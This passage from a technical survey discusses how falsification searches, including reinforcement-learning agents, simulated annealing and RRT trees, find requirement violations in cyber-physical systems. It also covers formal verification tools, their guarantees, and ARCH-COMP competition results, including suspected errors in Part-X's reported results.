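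Rounding can't explain the zeros, because the competition's report lists volumes as small as 0.0027% in the same column. The benchmarks haven't changed since the 2025 competition, which Part-X's results come from. Different input formats are also an unlikely explanation. Part-X might have used coarser signals than random search did for the car, because the rules there set only a minimum time between jumps. But the chasing-cars format fixes exactly 20 segments, and the intervals for CC1, CC2, CC3 and CC5 are still too high.

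Part-X's own tests suggest an error in its models. On CC1, it needed 17.6 simulations on average to find its first violation, which suggests a violating volume of about 6%, in line with random search. If the volume were at least 28%, evenly spread tests would find a violation within about four simulations on average. The tests therefore seem sound, and the error probably arises when the Gaussian processes estimate robustness between them. With few tests in 40 dimensions, the models' predictions are uncertain almost everywhere, and Part-X may count uncertain areas as violating. On AT52, robustness jumps when the gear changes, so a smooth model may treat scattered violations as isolated points with no volume.

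The F-16 result probably has a different cause. Part-X found no violation in ten runs and reported an interval of 0 to 0 for the violating volume. Random search found a violation in all ten of its runs, after 147 simulations on average, which implies a volume of about 0.7%. Part-X ran up to 20,000 tests, which should have included many violations even if its models were poor. The input format can't be responsible, because this benchmark has no input signals. A difference in the simulation set-up is more likely. In the experiments by Pedrielli and colleagues, raising the starting altitude from 2,300 to 2,400 feet removed every violation. The competition's validation tool doesn't support the F-16 model, so the organisers had no automatic way to catch such a difference.

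A small batch of uniform random tests would reveal many of these errors. If the volume for AT6b were 3.4%, the lower end of Part-X's interval, 100 random tests would have a 97% chance of finding at least one violation. With the volume estimated from random search, the chance would be about 19%.

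## Proofs that a search will eventually find a violation

A search that never stops testing every part of the input space will eventually find any violation that occupies a nonzero volume of that space. The proof is short and also covers learning agents that keep exploring. But it doesn't limit how long the search may take, and the convergence claims made for deep reinforcement learning don't show that the agents explore enough. Reserving a tenth of the episodes for random search guarantees that such a violation will eventually be found, and keeps the expected number of episodes within ten times that of random search alone. Some methods from robot motion planning give a definite answer in finite time, but they need access to the system's state and a limit on how quickly its behaviour can change.

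### Why the guarantee is easy to get

Suppose that each episode has a probability of at least c of testing an input that violates the requirement, whatever the earlier episodes found.

1. Each episode misses the violation with probability at most 1 − c.
2. N episodes in a row miss it with probability at most (1 − c)ᴺ.
3. If c is greater than zero, this probability shrinks towards zero as N grows, so a search that runs forever finds a violation with probability one.

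For uniform random search, c is the falsifying volume. The proof doesn't involve robustness, rewards or learning, so even a search with a badly designed reward can have this property.

For random draws to find a violation, the violating inputs must fill some volume. They always do if robustness changes continuously with the input, because inputs close enough to one with negative robustness then have negative robustness too. In a system that switches modes, a violation could occur at only one exact throttle value, which random draws would hit with probability zero.

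The proof gives no upper limit on the number of tests needed, because the falsifying volume can be arbitrarily small. To set a limit, the engineer has to choose the smallest volume that matters. If that volume is a fraction p₀ of the search space, about 3/p₀ random tests have a 95% chance of finding a violation at least that large.

Exploration can also fade over time, as long as it doesn't fade too quickly. If the chance of finding a violation in episode i is 0.1/i, the chances add up to infinity and the search eventually succeeds. The search has a 50% chance of success after about 530 episodes and a 95% chance after about five trillion. If the chance is 0.1/i² instead, the sum is finite, and the search has an 84% chance of never finding the violation.

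### Simulated annealing

*Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues, 2011) treats falsification as global optimisation and chooses inputs by random sampling. Simulated annealing, a common method for this, accepts an input whose robustness is worse by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T). The temperature T falls during the search, so the method becomes less likely to accept worse inputs.

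Earlier theorems showed that simulated annealing converges to the global minimum if the search space is discrete, or if the function is continuous on a closed and bounded space. Neither case covers a car whose robustness jumps when the gearbox shifts. Abbas and Fainekos (2012), in *Convergence proofs for Simulated Annealing falsification of safety properties*, derive conditions under which the method also converges for discontinuous functions and for functions that give each run several scores.

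Convergence can require very slow cooling. On a discrete space, a classical theorem covers the temperature schedule T = D/ln(1 + t), where t counts the steps. The method converges if D is at least the depth of the deepest local minimum that isn't global. If that depth is 10 units and D = 10, T reaches 1 after about 22,000 steps and 0.5 after about 485 million. Engineers usually cool much faster, so the theorem doesn't apply to their searches.

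A falsifier needs less than these theorems prove, because it stops at the first violation and doesn't have to settle at the minimum. Abbas and colleagues use hit-and-run sampling, which picks a random direction from the current input and then a random point along that line. If the point can be anywhere on the line within a ten-dimensional unit cube, each step's chance of hitting a given region is at least 0.8 millionths of a uniform draw's chance. This bound holds at any temperature, so the short proof applies without a cooling schedule.

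*Simulated Annealing* (Lecchini-Visintini, Lygeros and Maciejowski, 2007) gives a version of simulated annealing with finite-time guarantees for any problem on a bounded continuous space. Such guarantees must allow for error because the set of inputs that cause a violation can always be too small to find in the available number of tests.

### Q-learning and tree search

Q-learning keeps a table with an estimated future reward for each state-action pair. A standard theorem shows that the estimates converge to the correct values with probability one if there are finitely many states and actions, the agent tries every pair infinitely often, and its learning rate falls at a suitable speed.

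If a violation in a deterministic simulator depends on taking a particular action in a particular state, a falsifier that meets the requirement to try every state-action pair infinitely often will find it. The agent causes the violation the first time it tries that pair, whether or not its estimates have converged. Convergence can even lead the agent away from a violation. In the earlier example of a cart between two limits, the policy with the highest return holds the cart safely against the buffer, so an agent with perfect estimates would choose that policy every time.

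When tree search with upper confidence bounds chooses an action, it adds an exploration bonus of √(2 ln n / nₐ) to each action's average score, where n is the number of visits to that point in the tree and nₐ is the number of times the search has tried the action there. Because ln n grows without limit, the bonus of a neglected action eventually outweighs any difference in average scores. With finitely many actions and steps, the search therefore eventually tries every sequence of actions.

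A search that is guaranteed to find a violation eventually can still take extremely long. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and one of two actions always scores 0.9 lower than the other. The search takes the lower-scoring action about 15 times in its first 1,500 tests and 34 times in its first million. If the violation also requires a lower-scoring action at the next step, only about four of those 34 tests take it. The guarantee also covers only the action values in the search tree. If the engineer allows only throttle settings of 0, 50 and 100, the search never tests 75.

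### What changes with a deep network

The theorem for Q-learning doesn't apply when a neural network is trained on a continuous system. An agent almost never returns to exactly the same state, so it can't try every pair of state and action even once. The network also has no separate entry for each pair, so training it on one state changes its estimates for others, and the estimates may never settle.

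The missing exploration condition matters more for finding violations than the unsettled estimates. Training a deep network does not guarantee that the probability of testing each region stays above a fixed minimum. Some agents add normally distributed noise to the network's output, which leaves every action possible but can make some extremely unlikely. If the network outputs zero throttle and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the throttle exceeds 90 about once in 10¹⁹ steps. Agents such as A3C can learn how much to vary their actions, so the variation may shrink towards zero. A small reward for randomness discourages this but sets no minimum. Akazaki and colleagues, who tested A3C, give no convergence theorem for their agents.

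### The convergence claims of the 2026 successor

*Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robustness Falsification of Partially Observable Cyber-Physical Systems* analyzes convergence, soundness and completeness, but guarantees only soundness. Its abstract presents this analysis as support for the method.

Soundness means that every reported counterexample is real. The method simulates each candidate again, calculates its robustness from the exact formula and reports it only if the value is negative. This works if the simulator is deterministic and the monitor is correct, even if the search chooses inputs at random. A sound search can still miss violations.

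The authors accept that they can't formally guarantee convergence when they use deep reinforcement learning on a black box. They argue that frequent rewards and the network's design help training, and report that performance usually stabilises within 100 to 150 episodes. But stable performance doesn't show that the agent is still exploring. The agent in the cart example also stabilises, in its case after five episodes, and then almost never finds the violation.

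The paper adopts the asymptotic definition of completeness but does not prove that its method meets it, and states no condition on exploration. The authors write that their reward and network enhance completeness by guiding the agent towards low robustness and away from implausible inputs. This may well make the search faster, but it could also remove the guarantee. If the agent stops trying some inputs because they seem implausible, it will never find a violation among them.

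The DDQN version of the agent may be complete simply because it sometimes acts at random. The paper's baseline DDQN agents choose actions at random, at a rate that falls from 100% of steps to 1% and stays there. If the new DDQN agent does the same, every sequence of its discrete actions always has some chance of occurring. With six actions and ten steps, the chance of a given sequence is only guaranteed to be at least about 10⁻²⁸ per episode.

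### Reserving whole episodes for random search

Taking random actions at occasional steps is a poor way to keep an agent exploring. Suppose a violation requires the input to be in a particular tenth of its range at each of ten steps, and the agent's own choices are never in that tenth. If the agent acts randomly with probability 0.1 at each step, each step succeeds with probability 0.01 and the whole episode with probability 10⁻²⁰. At one episode per second, the search would take about three trillion years on average to find the violation.

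The engineer can instead apply the same amount of randomness to whole episodes, by ignoring the agent in one episode out of ten and drawing the entire input at random. Such an episode succeeds with probability 10⁻¹⁰, so the average probability over all episodes is 10⁻¹¹. This makes the search a billion times shorter, though still far too long to be practical.

If every tenth episode is random and the falsifying volume is p, the search needs at most 10/p episodes on average for any agent, even one that learns nothing or the wrong thing. This is ten times the 1/p average of random search. The search is shorter if the agent finds a violation before a random episode produces one.

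| Share of random episodes | Highest expected cost, compared with random search | Extra cost if the agent would have succeeded alone, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 times | About 1% |
| 10% | 10 times | About 11% |
| 50% | 2 times | 100% |

On AT6b, for example, CRLFal needed 53 simulations per counterexample and random search needed 472. Reserving a tenth of the episodes for random search would raise CRLFal's figure to about 59, if the random episodes didn't disturb its training. On a requirement where the agent found no counterexamples, the combined search would need at most ten times as many simulations as random search alone.

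In the cart example, an agent that settled on pushing right had a detection power of 15%, and scattered random actions barely changed it. But if 150 of 1,500 episodes are fully random, the detection power exceeds 99%, because one random action sequence in 32 causes the violation.

If the search finds no violation, the engineer can also use the random episodes alone to calculate an upper bound on the falsifying volume, because they are independent of the agent. With 150 such episodes and no violation, the volume is below about 2% with 95% confidence. Agents that learn from stored records, such as DDPG and DQN, can train on the random episodes too.

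The engineer still has to choose how to generate the random signals. Rapid random changes in the throttle cancel out, so some of the reserved episodes could hold each random value for five or ten seconds, while the rest change it at every step. The cap then applies to each kind of signal, in proportion to its share of all episodes.

### Searches that finish at a stated resolution

A guarantee that holds only in the limit is useless for a search that has to stop. Bhatia and Frazzoli (2008), in *Sampling-Based Resolution-Complete Algorithms for Safety Falsification of Linear Systems*, illustrate this with a point that moves in a plane at limited speed. If a random tree of trajectories stops growing just before it reaches the unsafe area, the system looks safe.

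Their resolution-complete algorithms search a series of increasingly large input sets that approach the full set of permitted inputs. The search of each set ends in finite time and either finds a counterexample or guarantees that the states reachable with those inputs don't overlap the unsafe area, except perhaps at their boundary. The guarantee covers runs of any length.

Resolution here means the share of the permitted input strength that the guarantee covers. Suppose the search uses at most 90% of that strength to reach one point in a small cell of states. If the cell is small enough, the remaining 10% could have steered the system to any other point in it, so the search can mark the whole cell as reachable. Raising the 90% limit towards 100% leaves less spare strength, so the cells must be smaller.

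AT1 shows why an engineer should read the stated resolution carefully. At full throttle, the car exceeds its limit by only a fifth of a unit, so a guarantee that left out the top few percent of the throttle range could be correct and still not cover this violation.

Bhatia and Frazzoli's algorithm uses the system's equations, so black-box access is not enough. The system's next state must be a linear function of its current state and input, or the system must switch between several such functions. It must also be stable, and its inputs must be able to steer it in every direction. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

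#### The role of the Lipschitz constant

*Sampling-Based Falsification and Verification of Controllers for Continuous Dynamic Systems* (Cheng and Kumar, 2008) extends the idea to nonlinear systems over a limited time. Its algorithm picks a grid of starting states and a grid of input values. From each state it has reached, it applies every input value for a short time and records the resulting state.

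The search looks for runs that come within a margin ε of a violation. If the grids are fine enough and the search finds no such run, the system has no violation at all. The condition for "fine enough" is

λαₓ + γαᵤ < ε / L_b,

where αₓ and αᵤ measure the largest gaps in the grids of states and inputs, and L_b limits how quickly the requirement's score changes when the trajectory changes. The factors λ and γ measure how much small differences can grow during the run. They increase roughly as e^(LT), where T is the length of the run and L is the Lipschitz constant of the system's motion, which limits how quickly two nearby states can move apart.

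In one of Cheng and Kumar's examples, the only unknown is a starting value between 0 and 0.1, and each run lasts nine seconds. In the original units, L is 8.2, so λ is about 10³² and the gaps would have to be smaller than 10⁻³². Measuring the variable on a different scale reduces λ to 1,340. With a margin of 0.5, the search then needed about 140 starting values, but one run came within the margin, so the result was inconclusive. With a margin of 0.05, the search needed about 2,000 and showed that the system was safe.

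A search with access to the state needs fewer simulations because it can merge runs that arrive in the same cell. With two inputs, ten values for each and ten steps, there are 10²⁰ input sequences. If the state has three variables, each divided into 100 bands, there are only a million cells, and trying all 100 input combinations from each takes 100 million short simulations. The search must be able to read the state, save it and restart from it, and the cells must be small enough to satisfy the condition on λ.

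Cheng and Kumar accept that their condition is conservative and that most practical problems would need very fine grids. The engineer also has to know L. Simulations can provide a lower bound on L but not an upper bound, and an estimate that is too low makes the guarantee invalid. As with the covering bound for robustness, a system that jumps between modes may have no finite L.

### Falsifiers based on motion planning

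RRT, the planning method that extends a tree towards random target states, needs no value for L while it runs, but it is guaranteed only to find a violation eventually. Researchers long disagreed about when even this guarantee holds. In *Probabilistic completeness of RRT for geometric and kinodynamic planning with forward propagation*, Kleinbort, Solovey and colleagues (2018) proved it for trees that grow by applying random inputs for random lengths of time. They assume that the system's motion is Lipschitz continuous and that a solution exists with some clearance around it. For a falsifier, the clearance assumption means that trajectories close to the violating one must also violate the requirement.

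The proof covers the violating trajectory with a chain of small balls. From any state in one ball, a random input has at least some fixed chance of reaching the next, so the tree eventually reaches the end of the chain. The original proof for systems with dynamics contained an error because it used balls of equal size. *Corrections to “Probabilistic Completeness of RRT for Geometric and Kinodynamic Planning With Forward Propagation”* fixes the error by using balls of increasing size.

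A tree keeps its partial successes, unlike an agent that starts over every episode. In the ten-step example, suppose the search picks the right saved state once in 1,000 attempts and a random input then succeeds one time in ten. Each step takes 10,000 attempts on average, so all ten take 100,000 short simulations, compared with ten billion complete random episodes. But the chance of picking the right state can be tiny when the state has many variables. Esposito (2013), in *Conditional Density Growth (CDG) model*, notes that there is little analysis of how quickly these trees cover the space.

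#### Trees of complete tests

Elimelech and colleagues build a tree in which each node is a complete test. In their experiments, a test places three obstacles on a track, and a car with a neural network controller tries to drive past them. The search creates a new test by moving some of the obstacles in an earlier one. It then restarts the simulation from the moment the car's sensor would first detect the change.

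The paper cites earlier work to argue that growing the tree this way should preserve probabilistic completeness, but it doesn't prove this for its own method. For some versions, a short proof gives both the guarantee and a limit on how much search is needed.

- The simplest version replaces one, two or all three obstacles, with equal probability, and draws the new positions uniformly. A third of its tests are therefore completely random, so it needs at most three times as many tests as random search on average.
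- The full RRT version draws a new random test in 20% of its iterations, simulates it and checks it for a violation. Each iteration also extends the tree by one test, which makes 1.2 tests per iteration. On average, the search needs at most six times as many tests as random search.
- A simplified RRT version draws the same random tests but doesn't simulate them. It uses them only to choose which part of the tree to extend, so it loses the limit of six.

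The simplified version still has a guarantee in theory, because it moves obstacles by normally distributed distances (standard deviation 2), which leaves every position possible. But the longest track is 22 units, and moving an obstacle from one end to the other in a single change is about 10⁻²⁷ times as likely as leaving it near its current position.

On that track, random search needed 240 tests on average, the full RRT version 120 and the simplified version 110. The full version has a firm limit on the number of tests it can need, and this guarantee added few tests, if any. With only 20 runs of each version, a small difference can't be measured. The greedy version, which always extends the test that came closest to a collision, needed 143.

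### Adding a learned guide

An engineer can add a learned guide to any of these searches without losing the guarantee, as long as the guide doesn't control the whole search. Kuřátko and Ratschan (2014), in *Combined Global and Local Search for the Falsification of Hybrid Systems*, use the same principle without learning. Their local search uses derivatives to improve promising trajectories quickly, while a global search guarantees convergence.

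In a tree search such as RRT, an agent could choose which saved state to extend and which input to apply in most iterations, and the rest would follow the original random rule. The proof by Kleinbort and colleagues should still apply, because the agent's extra branches don't remove any states from the tree. They can still slow the search, because a random iteration extends the state nearest to its sample, and that may be one the agent added instead of a useful one. Reserving a share of iterations for the random rule therefore doesn't limit search time as simply as reserving whole episodes does.

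The guide can have even more freedom in a resolution-complete search. The list of state and input combinations to try is finite, so a neural network can order the whole list, provided it doesn't delete any combination, however unpromising. A good order can lead to a violation after the search has tried only a small part of the list. If there is no violation, the search has to try every combination, so even a perfect guide can't shorten it.

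## Proving that no violation exists

Simulations alone can't prove that a continuous system has no violations. A proof also needs the system's equations, a limit on how fast its behaviour can change, or a finite approximation with a known error. With equations, current tools have proved requirements over a limited time for nonlinear models with up to 15 state variables, often within minutes, but they can't decide some problems with only four. Learning can supply parts of a proof, such as a candidate certificate, but a separate calculation has to show that they are correct.

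### What has to be added

The covering bound holds because a second system can match every test result and still fail between the tested points. Each of the three additions rules out such a system in a different way.

- Equations let a program calculate with whole sets of states, so it can follow all the permitted inputs at once.
- A limit on change lets one simulation speak for its neighbourhood. Resolution-complete search uses such a limit.
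- A finite abstraction groups the continuous states into finitely many cells, so a program can check every path between cells. The result applies to the original only if the engineer knows how far the two can differ.

Checking a finite model doesn't prove that the system has no violation if the size of the model's error is unknown. This is the case for FalCAuN, which learns a finite model of the car and checks all of it against the requirement. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes the learned model as an approximation of a system that may have infinitely many states. So the car may still have a violation even if FalCAuN finds none in its model.

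### Undecidability and small numerical errors

A hybrid system combines continuous motion with sudden changes of mode, like a car with a gearbox. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (1995), Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every hybrid system, whether it can reach a given set of states. Their proof builds hybrid systems that imitate a simple computer with two counters, storing the counts in continuous variables. An algorithm that decided reachability could then decide whether any computer program ever stops, which is known to be impossible. They also found that the problem is decidable for systems in which each variable's rate of change stays between constant limits and the variable is reset whenever those limits change. Small extensions of this class make the problem undecidable.

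This proof relies on the imitated computer being able to run forever, so it doesn't apply to a simulator with a fixed horizon. Such a simulator always stops, and a digital computer can represent only finitely many inputs, so an engineer could in principle run them all, but in practice there are too many. If each of ten control points could take only 1,000 values, there would be 10³⁰ inputs.

An exact answer about the underlying equations can be impossible even over bounded time. Deciding whether a trajectory touches the limit may require telling whether a calculated number is exactly zero or just extremely small, and no algorithm can always do that. Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014), in *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, avoid this problem by allowing a small error δ that the engineer chooses. If the time, number of mode changes and range of each variable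 are all limited, their procedure always stops with one of two answers.

- "Safe" means that the original system has no violation. The error δ doesn't weaken this answer.
- "δ-unsafe" means that a violation exists if every condition is relaxed by up to δ. The original system may or may not have one.

If a system is safe but a relaxation of size δ would make it unsafe, the procedure may give either answer. For AT1, the answer "safe" would be wrong for any δ, because full throttle takes the car to 120.2.

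The result shows that bounded-time verification is possible in principle for a very wide class of systems, but the known algorithms can take exponential time. It also requires the system's equations as formulas, so it gives no guarantee when the engineer can run a simulator but can't see its equations.

### Enclosing every reachable state

Reachability analysis calculates a set that contains every state the system could be in at each moment. The example below uses one variable, x, which starts anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1 and decays at a rate equal to its value. The time step is 0.1 seconds.

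1. Guess a range that contains x throughout the step, such as 0.7 to 1.2.
2. Use the equation to check the guess. If x stays in that range, it falls at a rate between 0.7 and 1.2 per second, so it loses at most 0.12 during the step. It therefore stays between 0.78 and 1.1, which is inside the guess. A theorem about differential equations then guarantees that no trajectory leaves the range. If the check fails, widen the guess or shorten the step.
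3. Compare the range with the requirement. If x must stay below 1.5, the requirement holds throughout this step.
4. Calculate the range at the end of the step, here 0.78 to 1.03, and start the next step from it.

If every step passes, the requirement holds for every starting value, including those that nobody simulated. For AT1, the tool would compare the highest speed in each enclosure with 120, up to the 20-second mark.

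The enclosures can grow even when the real set of states shrinks. In the example, x actually ends the step between 0.81 and 1.00. The simple method does not account for the fact that a trajectory with a higher value also falls faster. After ten steps, its range would be at least 2.6 times its starting width, while the true range would have shrunk to 37% of that width.

Modern tools limit this growth by tracking how each state depends on the starting state. JuliaReach, for example, represents the trajectories as polynomials in time and in the deviation from the middle of the starting set, plus an interval that bounds the remaining error. It checks each step much as described above. When an enclosure still becomes too wide, the engineer can split the starting set and analyse the parts separately.

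An enclosure that overlaps the unsafe states doesn't prove that a violation exists, because the system may never reach the states in the overlap. The enclosure can still help a falsifier. In *Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Symbolic Reachability and Trajectory Splicing*, Bogomolov, Frehse and colleagues (2019) use enclosures to constrain an optimiser, which then searches only where a violation might be. They report faster searches and more violations found on standard benchmarks.

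### Results on nonlinear systems

ARCH-COMP, which runs the falsification competition, also has verification categories. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) compares six tools on systems with nonlinear equations. The table shows five of the seven problems.

| Problem | State variables | Tools that completed it | Computation time |
|---|---|---|---|
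| Car following a planned path in traffic | 10 | 3 | 32 to 573 seconds |
| Two coupled oscillators | 5 | 4 | 0.4 to 1,028 seconds |
| Enzyme reactions, largest starting set | 7 | 5 | 0.9 to 1,820 seconds |
| Spacecraft approaching a station | 4 | 3 | 37 to 141 seconds |
| Power grid after a fault | 15, plus 27 algebraic equations | 1 | 299 seconds |

In the traffic problem, two disturbances affect the steering and acceleration. Each may take any value in its range at every moment, so no finite list of control points describes them, and a black-box search could never cover all the possible signals. But CORA, a MATLAB toolbox, used the system's equations to prove the requirements in 152 seconds. The disturbances are small, though, and a throttle that could take any value from 0 to 100 would make the enclosures grow much faster.

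JuliaReach finished this problem in 32 seconds, but it doesn't support disturbances that change over time. It treated each disturbance as an unknown constant, so its proof covers far fewer situations than CORA's.

The size of the starting set can matter as much as the number of variables. For the enzyme model, making the starting range ten times as wide in every variable raised CORA's time from 9 to 248 seconds. DynIbex, another of the tools, went from 12 to 1,820 seconds and had to split the starting set 64 times.

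Many of the successes also took expert work. On the oscillators, CORA's developers divided the starting set into 13 parts and added two artificial boundaries by hand to stop the enclosures from growing out of control. On the power grid, they used knowledge of the grid to divide it into two subsystems when estimating the approximation error. DynIbex could analyse only the first half-second of the five seconds required.

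Linear systems are much easier. Althoff (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Linear Dynamics*, describes a benchmark of a vibrating beam with 200 to 2,000 dimensions.

Independent evaluators also check the verification results by rerunning the tools. *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation* (2026) lists five tools for nonlinear systems and four for neural controllers, but none for falsification.

### Results on neural network controllers

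If a neural network controls the system, the tool also has to enclose all the outputs the network could produce each time the network acts. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four tools on 12 such problems. Each network had at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The table shows how long three of the tools took to prove that the requirement holds for the full set of starting states.

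| Controlled system | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | Undecided |
| Same robot, robust training | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | Undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Undecided | No result | Undecided |
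| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | Undecided | Undecided | No result |

JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor's requirement only when the starting range of each of six variables was cut to a hundredth of its original width, which left a trillionth of the original volume. CROWN-Reach covered the whole original set by dividing it into 1,024 parts and analysing them in parallel.

Another year has passed without anyone settling whether the docking controller, which its developers trained with reinforcement learning, is safe. The spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that depends on its distance from the target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of proving safety to this nonlinear requirement. Simulations suggest that the controller is safe, but JuliaReach could prove this only when the starting velocities were at most half as large as the problem allows.

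Frequent control actions also make a proof harder, because the tool has to enclose the network's output at every action and each enclosure adds error. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, which requires 500 enclosures. CORA proved the requirement only for a starting range reduced to 40% of its original width in each of the four variables, which leaves 2.6% of the volume.

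Engineers can make a controller easier to verify by changing how they train it. The robot's second controller was trained on sets of states instead of single states. CORA needed 2.3 seconds for this controller, compared with 412 seconds for the standard one.

A proof covers only the model that the tool analysed. In the pendulum benchmark, the controller acts every 0.05 seconds, and three tools proved that it meets its requirement. The fourth tool, immrax, supports only controllers that act continuously, and it found a violation under that assumption. An engineer who relies on a proof has to check that the model's timing, disturbances and starting states match the real system.

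The same tools also look for violations, because a single run that violates the requirement disproves it. CORA first simulates random runs and, if one violates the requirement, encloses that run to rule out a numerical error. On the airplane and double pendulum problems, JuliaReach found violations by starting every varied quantity at its highest value.

These verdicts are nearly the same as in 2025. The main improvement was speed, with JuliaReach's time on one double pendulum problem falling from 40 minutes to 14.

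### Reinforcement learning on a finite abstraction

*Formal Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Space MDPs via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Lavaei, Somenzi and colleagues, 2020) combines learning with a finite abstraction that has a known error. The method divides the states of a random system into cells and chooses a representative point in each. The agent learns on this finite version to maximise the probability of reaching a goal by a deadline, and nobody has to calculate the transition probabilities. The paper uses the method to train controllers, but a falsifier could use it with a violation of the requirement as the goal.

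The error bound comes from comparing a single step in the two systems.

1. Moving from the true state to the representative point changes the state by at most the cell's diameter, δ.
2. Let H limit how quickly the probability density of the next state changes with the current state. The density then changes by at most Hδ at any point.
3. If the state space has volume V, the probability of any event in the next step changes by at most HδV.
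4. Over T steps, the errors add up to at most T × H × δ × V.

If no strategy causes a violation with probability above q in the finite version, no strategy causes one with probability above q + THδV in the original.

For example, suppose one state variable runs from 0 to 1, each step adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the deadline is 20 steps. H is then about 24, so an error below 1% requires about 48,000 cells. Three variables with the same H and cell width would require about 10¹⁴ cells.

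Halving the noise makes H four times as large. Without noise, the next state has no density and the bound doesn't exist, so the method doesn't apply to a deterministic model such as the car.

The error bound is certain if H is correct, but it bounds a probability, so it can't show that no violation exists. The value of q is also an estimate from Q-learning, which converges to the right value only in the limit. After a finite number of episodes, the engineer therefore needs a further allowance for estimation error. Lavaei and colleagues demonstrated their method on room temperature, road traffic and a seven-dimensional model of a car.

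#### Why deadlines matter

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) examines when learning can give a guarantee after a finite number of samples. Linear temporal logic (LTL) resembles STL but describes a sequence of steps instead of continuous signals. A goal is "PAC-learnable" (probably approximately correct) if an agent can, with high probability, find a nearly optimal policy using a number of samples that depends only on the required accuracy, the confidence and the size of the system. Yang, Littman and Carbin proved that an LTL goal is PAC-learnable exactly when whether it is met can always be decided within a fixed number of steps.

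Suppose a system can fail only through a rare event that has probability p at each step. With no time limit, the system eventually fails with probability 1 if p is positive, and never fails if p is 0. An agent that has observed a million steps without a failure can't distinguish p = 0 from p = 10⁻¹², so it can't tell whether the probability of eventual failure is 0 or 1. No fixed number of samples is enough, because p can always be smaller.

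If an event has probability p at each step and the deadline is 20 steps, the probability that it causes a failure is at most 20p. When p is 10⁻¹², ignoring the event changes the computed failure probability by at most 2 × 10⁻¹¹, which is negligible in practice.

Requirements for falsification usually have time bounds, so this negative result doesn't apply to them. But the positive result allows a small error in the probability, so it doesn't rule out rare violations. It also assumes a finite number of states and doesn't extend to a neural network trained on a continuous system.

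### Learned sensitivity

DryVR, which Fan, Qi and colleagues introduced in *DryVR: Data-Driven Verification and Compositional Reasoning for Automotive Systems* (2017), learns how quickly trajectories move apart. The engineer supplies a graph of the system's modes and the possible switches between them, plus a simulator for the motion within each mode. The simulator can be a black box.

For each mode, DryVR looks for numbers K and γ such that two trajectories that start a distance r apart are at most K × e^(γt) × r apart at time t. It simulates pairs of trajectories and measures how the distance between them changes. Taking logarithms turns the search for K and γ into finding a straight line that lies above all the measured points, which a computer can do quickly.

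A single simulation can cover a whole region of starting points if there is a limit on how far trajectories move apart. Suppose a car's speed peaks at 110 in one simulation, the limit is 120, and the distance between any two trajectories grows at most fourfold during the run. Every run that starts within 2.5 units of the simulated one then stays below the limit. If two starting values each range over 50 units, 100 simulations cover all the combinations. Ten such values would take ten billion simulations. Systems whose trajectories move closer together need far fewer, because each simulation covers a larger region.

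In a hybrid system, a change of mode, such as a gear change, may cause a jump that no single limit on sensitivity could describe. The motion within each mode can still be smooth, so separating the modes avoids this problem. DryVR's examples include an automatic transmission and emergency braking.

The guarantee is probabilistic because the sensitivity comes from samples. If 3,000 newly drawn pairs all stay within the learned limit, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than one pair in a thousand exceeds it. If the engineer instead derives a valid limit from the equations, the same calculation gives a result that is certain for the model.

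### Learned barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves safety without following trajectories. It is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

- B is zero or negative at every starting state.
- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- Wherever B is zero, the system's motion doesn't increase it.

To reach an unsafe state, the system would have to cross from B ≤ 0 to B > 0, which the last condition is meant to prevent. To avoid exceptions when B is exactly zero, many tools require that B not increase anywhere, or that it strictly decrease at the boundary.

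For example, suppose a car's speed v changes at a rate of 0.1 × (u − v), where the input u can be anything from 0 to 115. The car starts at rest and must stay below 120. Let B = v − 118. When B = 0, the speed is 118 and its rate of change is at most 0.1 × (115 − 118) = −0.3, so the car always slows down and can never go faster than 118. This calculation covers every possible input signal for unlimited time.

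The difficulty is finding B. One approach trains a neural network to act as the function.

1. Train the network to meet the conditions at a sample of states.
2. Ask a solver to find any state where a condition fails.
3. If the solver finds one, add it to the training data and train again.
4. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the network is a valid certificate.

FOSSIL, a tool by Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), works this way. The final guarantee is certain for the model, however the network was trained, because the solver checks every state. Some solvers use the same δ-relaxation as Gao and colleagues, in which a proof that no failure exists is exact. A falsifier could help with the second step by finding failures quickly, but only the solver can finish the proof. The solver's work can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and larger networks also make it harder.

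PRoTECT, a newcomer to the 2026 competition, uses polynomials instead of neural networks. On the enzyme model, it proved safety for unlimited time in 4.4 seconds, although the problem required safety for only 20 time units. When a requirement has a deadline, B can depend on time as well as on the state. PRoTECT used such a certificate for the coupled oscillators and took 338 seconds. Geretti and colleagues note that PRoTECT's solver was numerically unstable on this problem and that the certificate is valid only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁷. An exact check would be needed to confirm the certificate without that tolerance.

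Polynomial certificates also take a lot of computation to find in high dimensions, because a polynomial of degree four has 330 coefficients in seven variables and 135,751 in 40. PRoTECT can't handle the cosine in the traffic model. If it finds no certificate for a system, the system may still be safe.

A short proof can replace a lot of computation when the equations have a convenient structure. In a chemical reaction benchmark, the tools had to show that the sum of three concentrations stays almost constant. The theorem prover KeYmaera X did this in 0.2 seconds by showing that the three rates of change add up to zero. Its proof holds for all reaction rates and unlimited time. The four tools that calculate enclosures took between 217 and 6,432 seconds on the hardest version of the benchmark.

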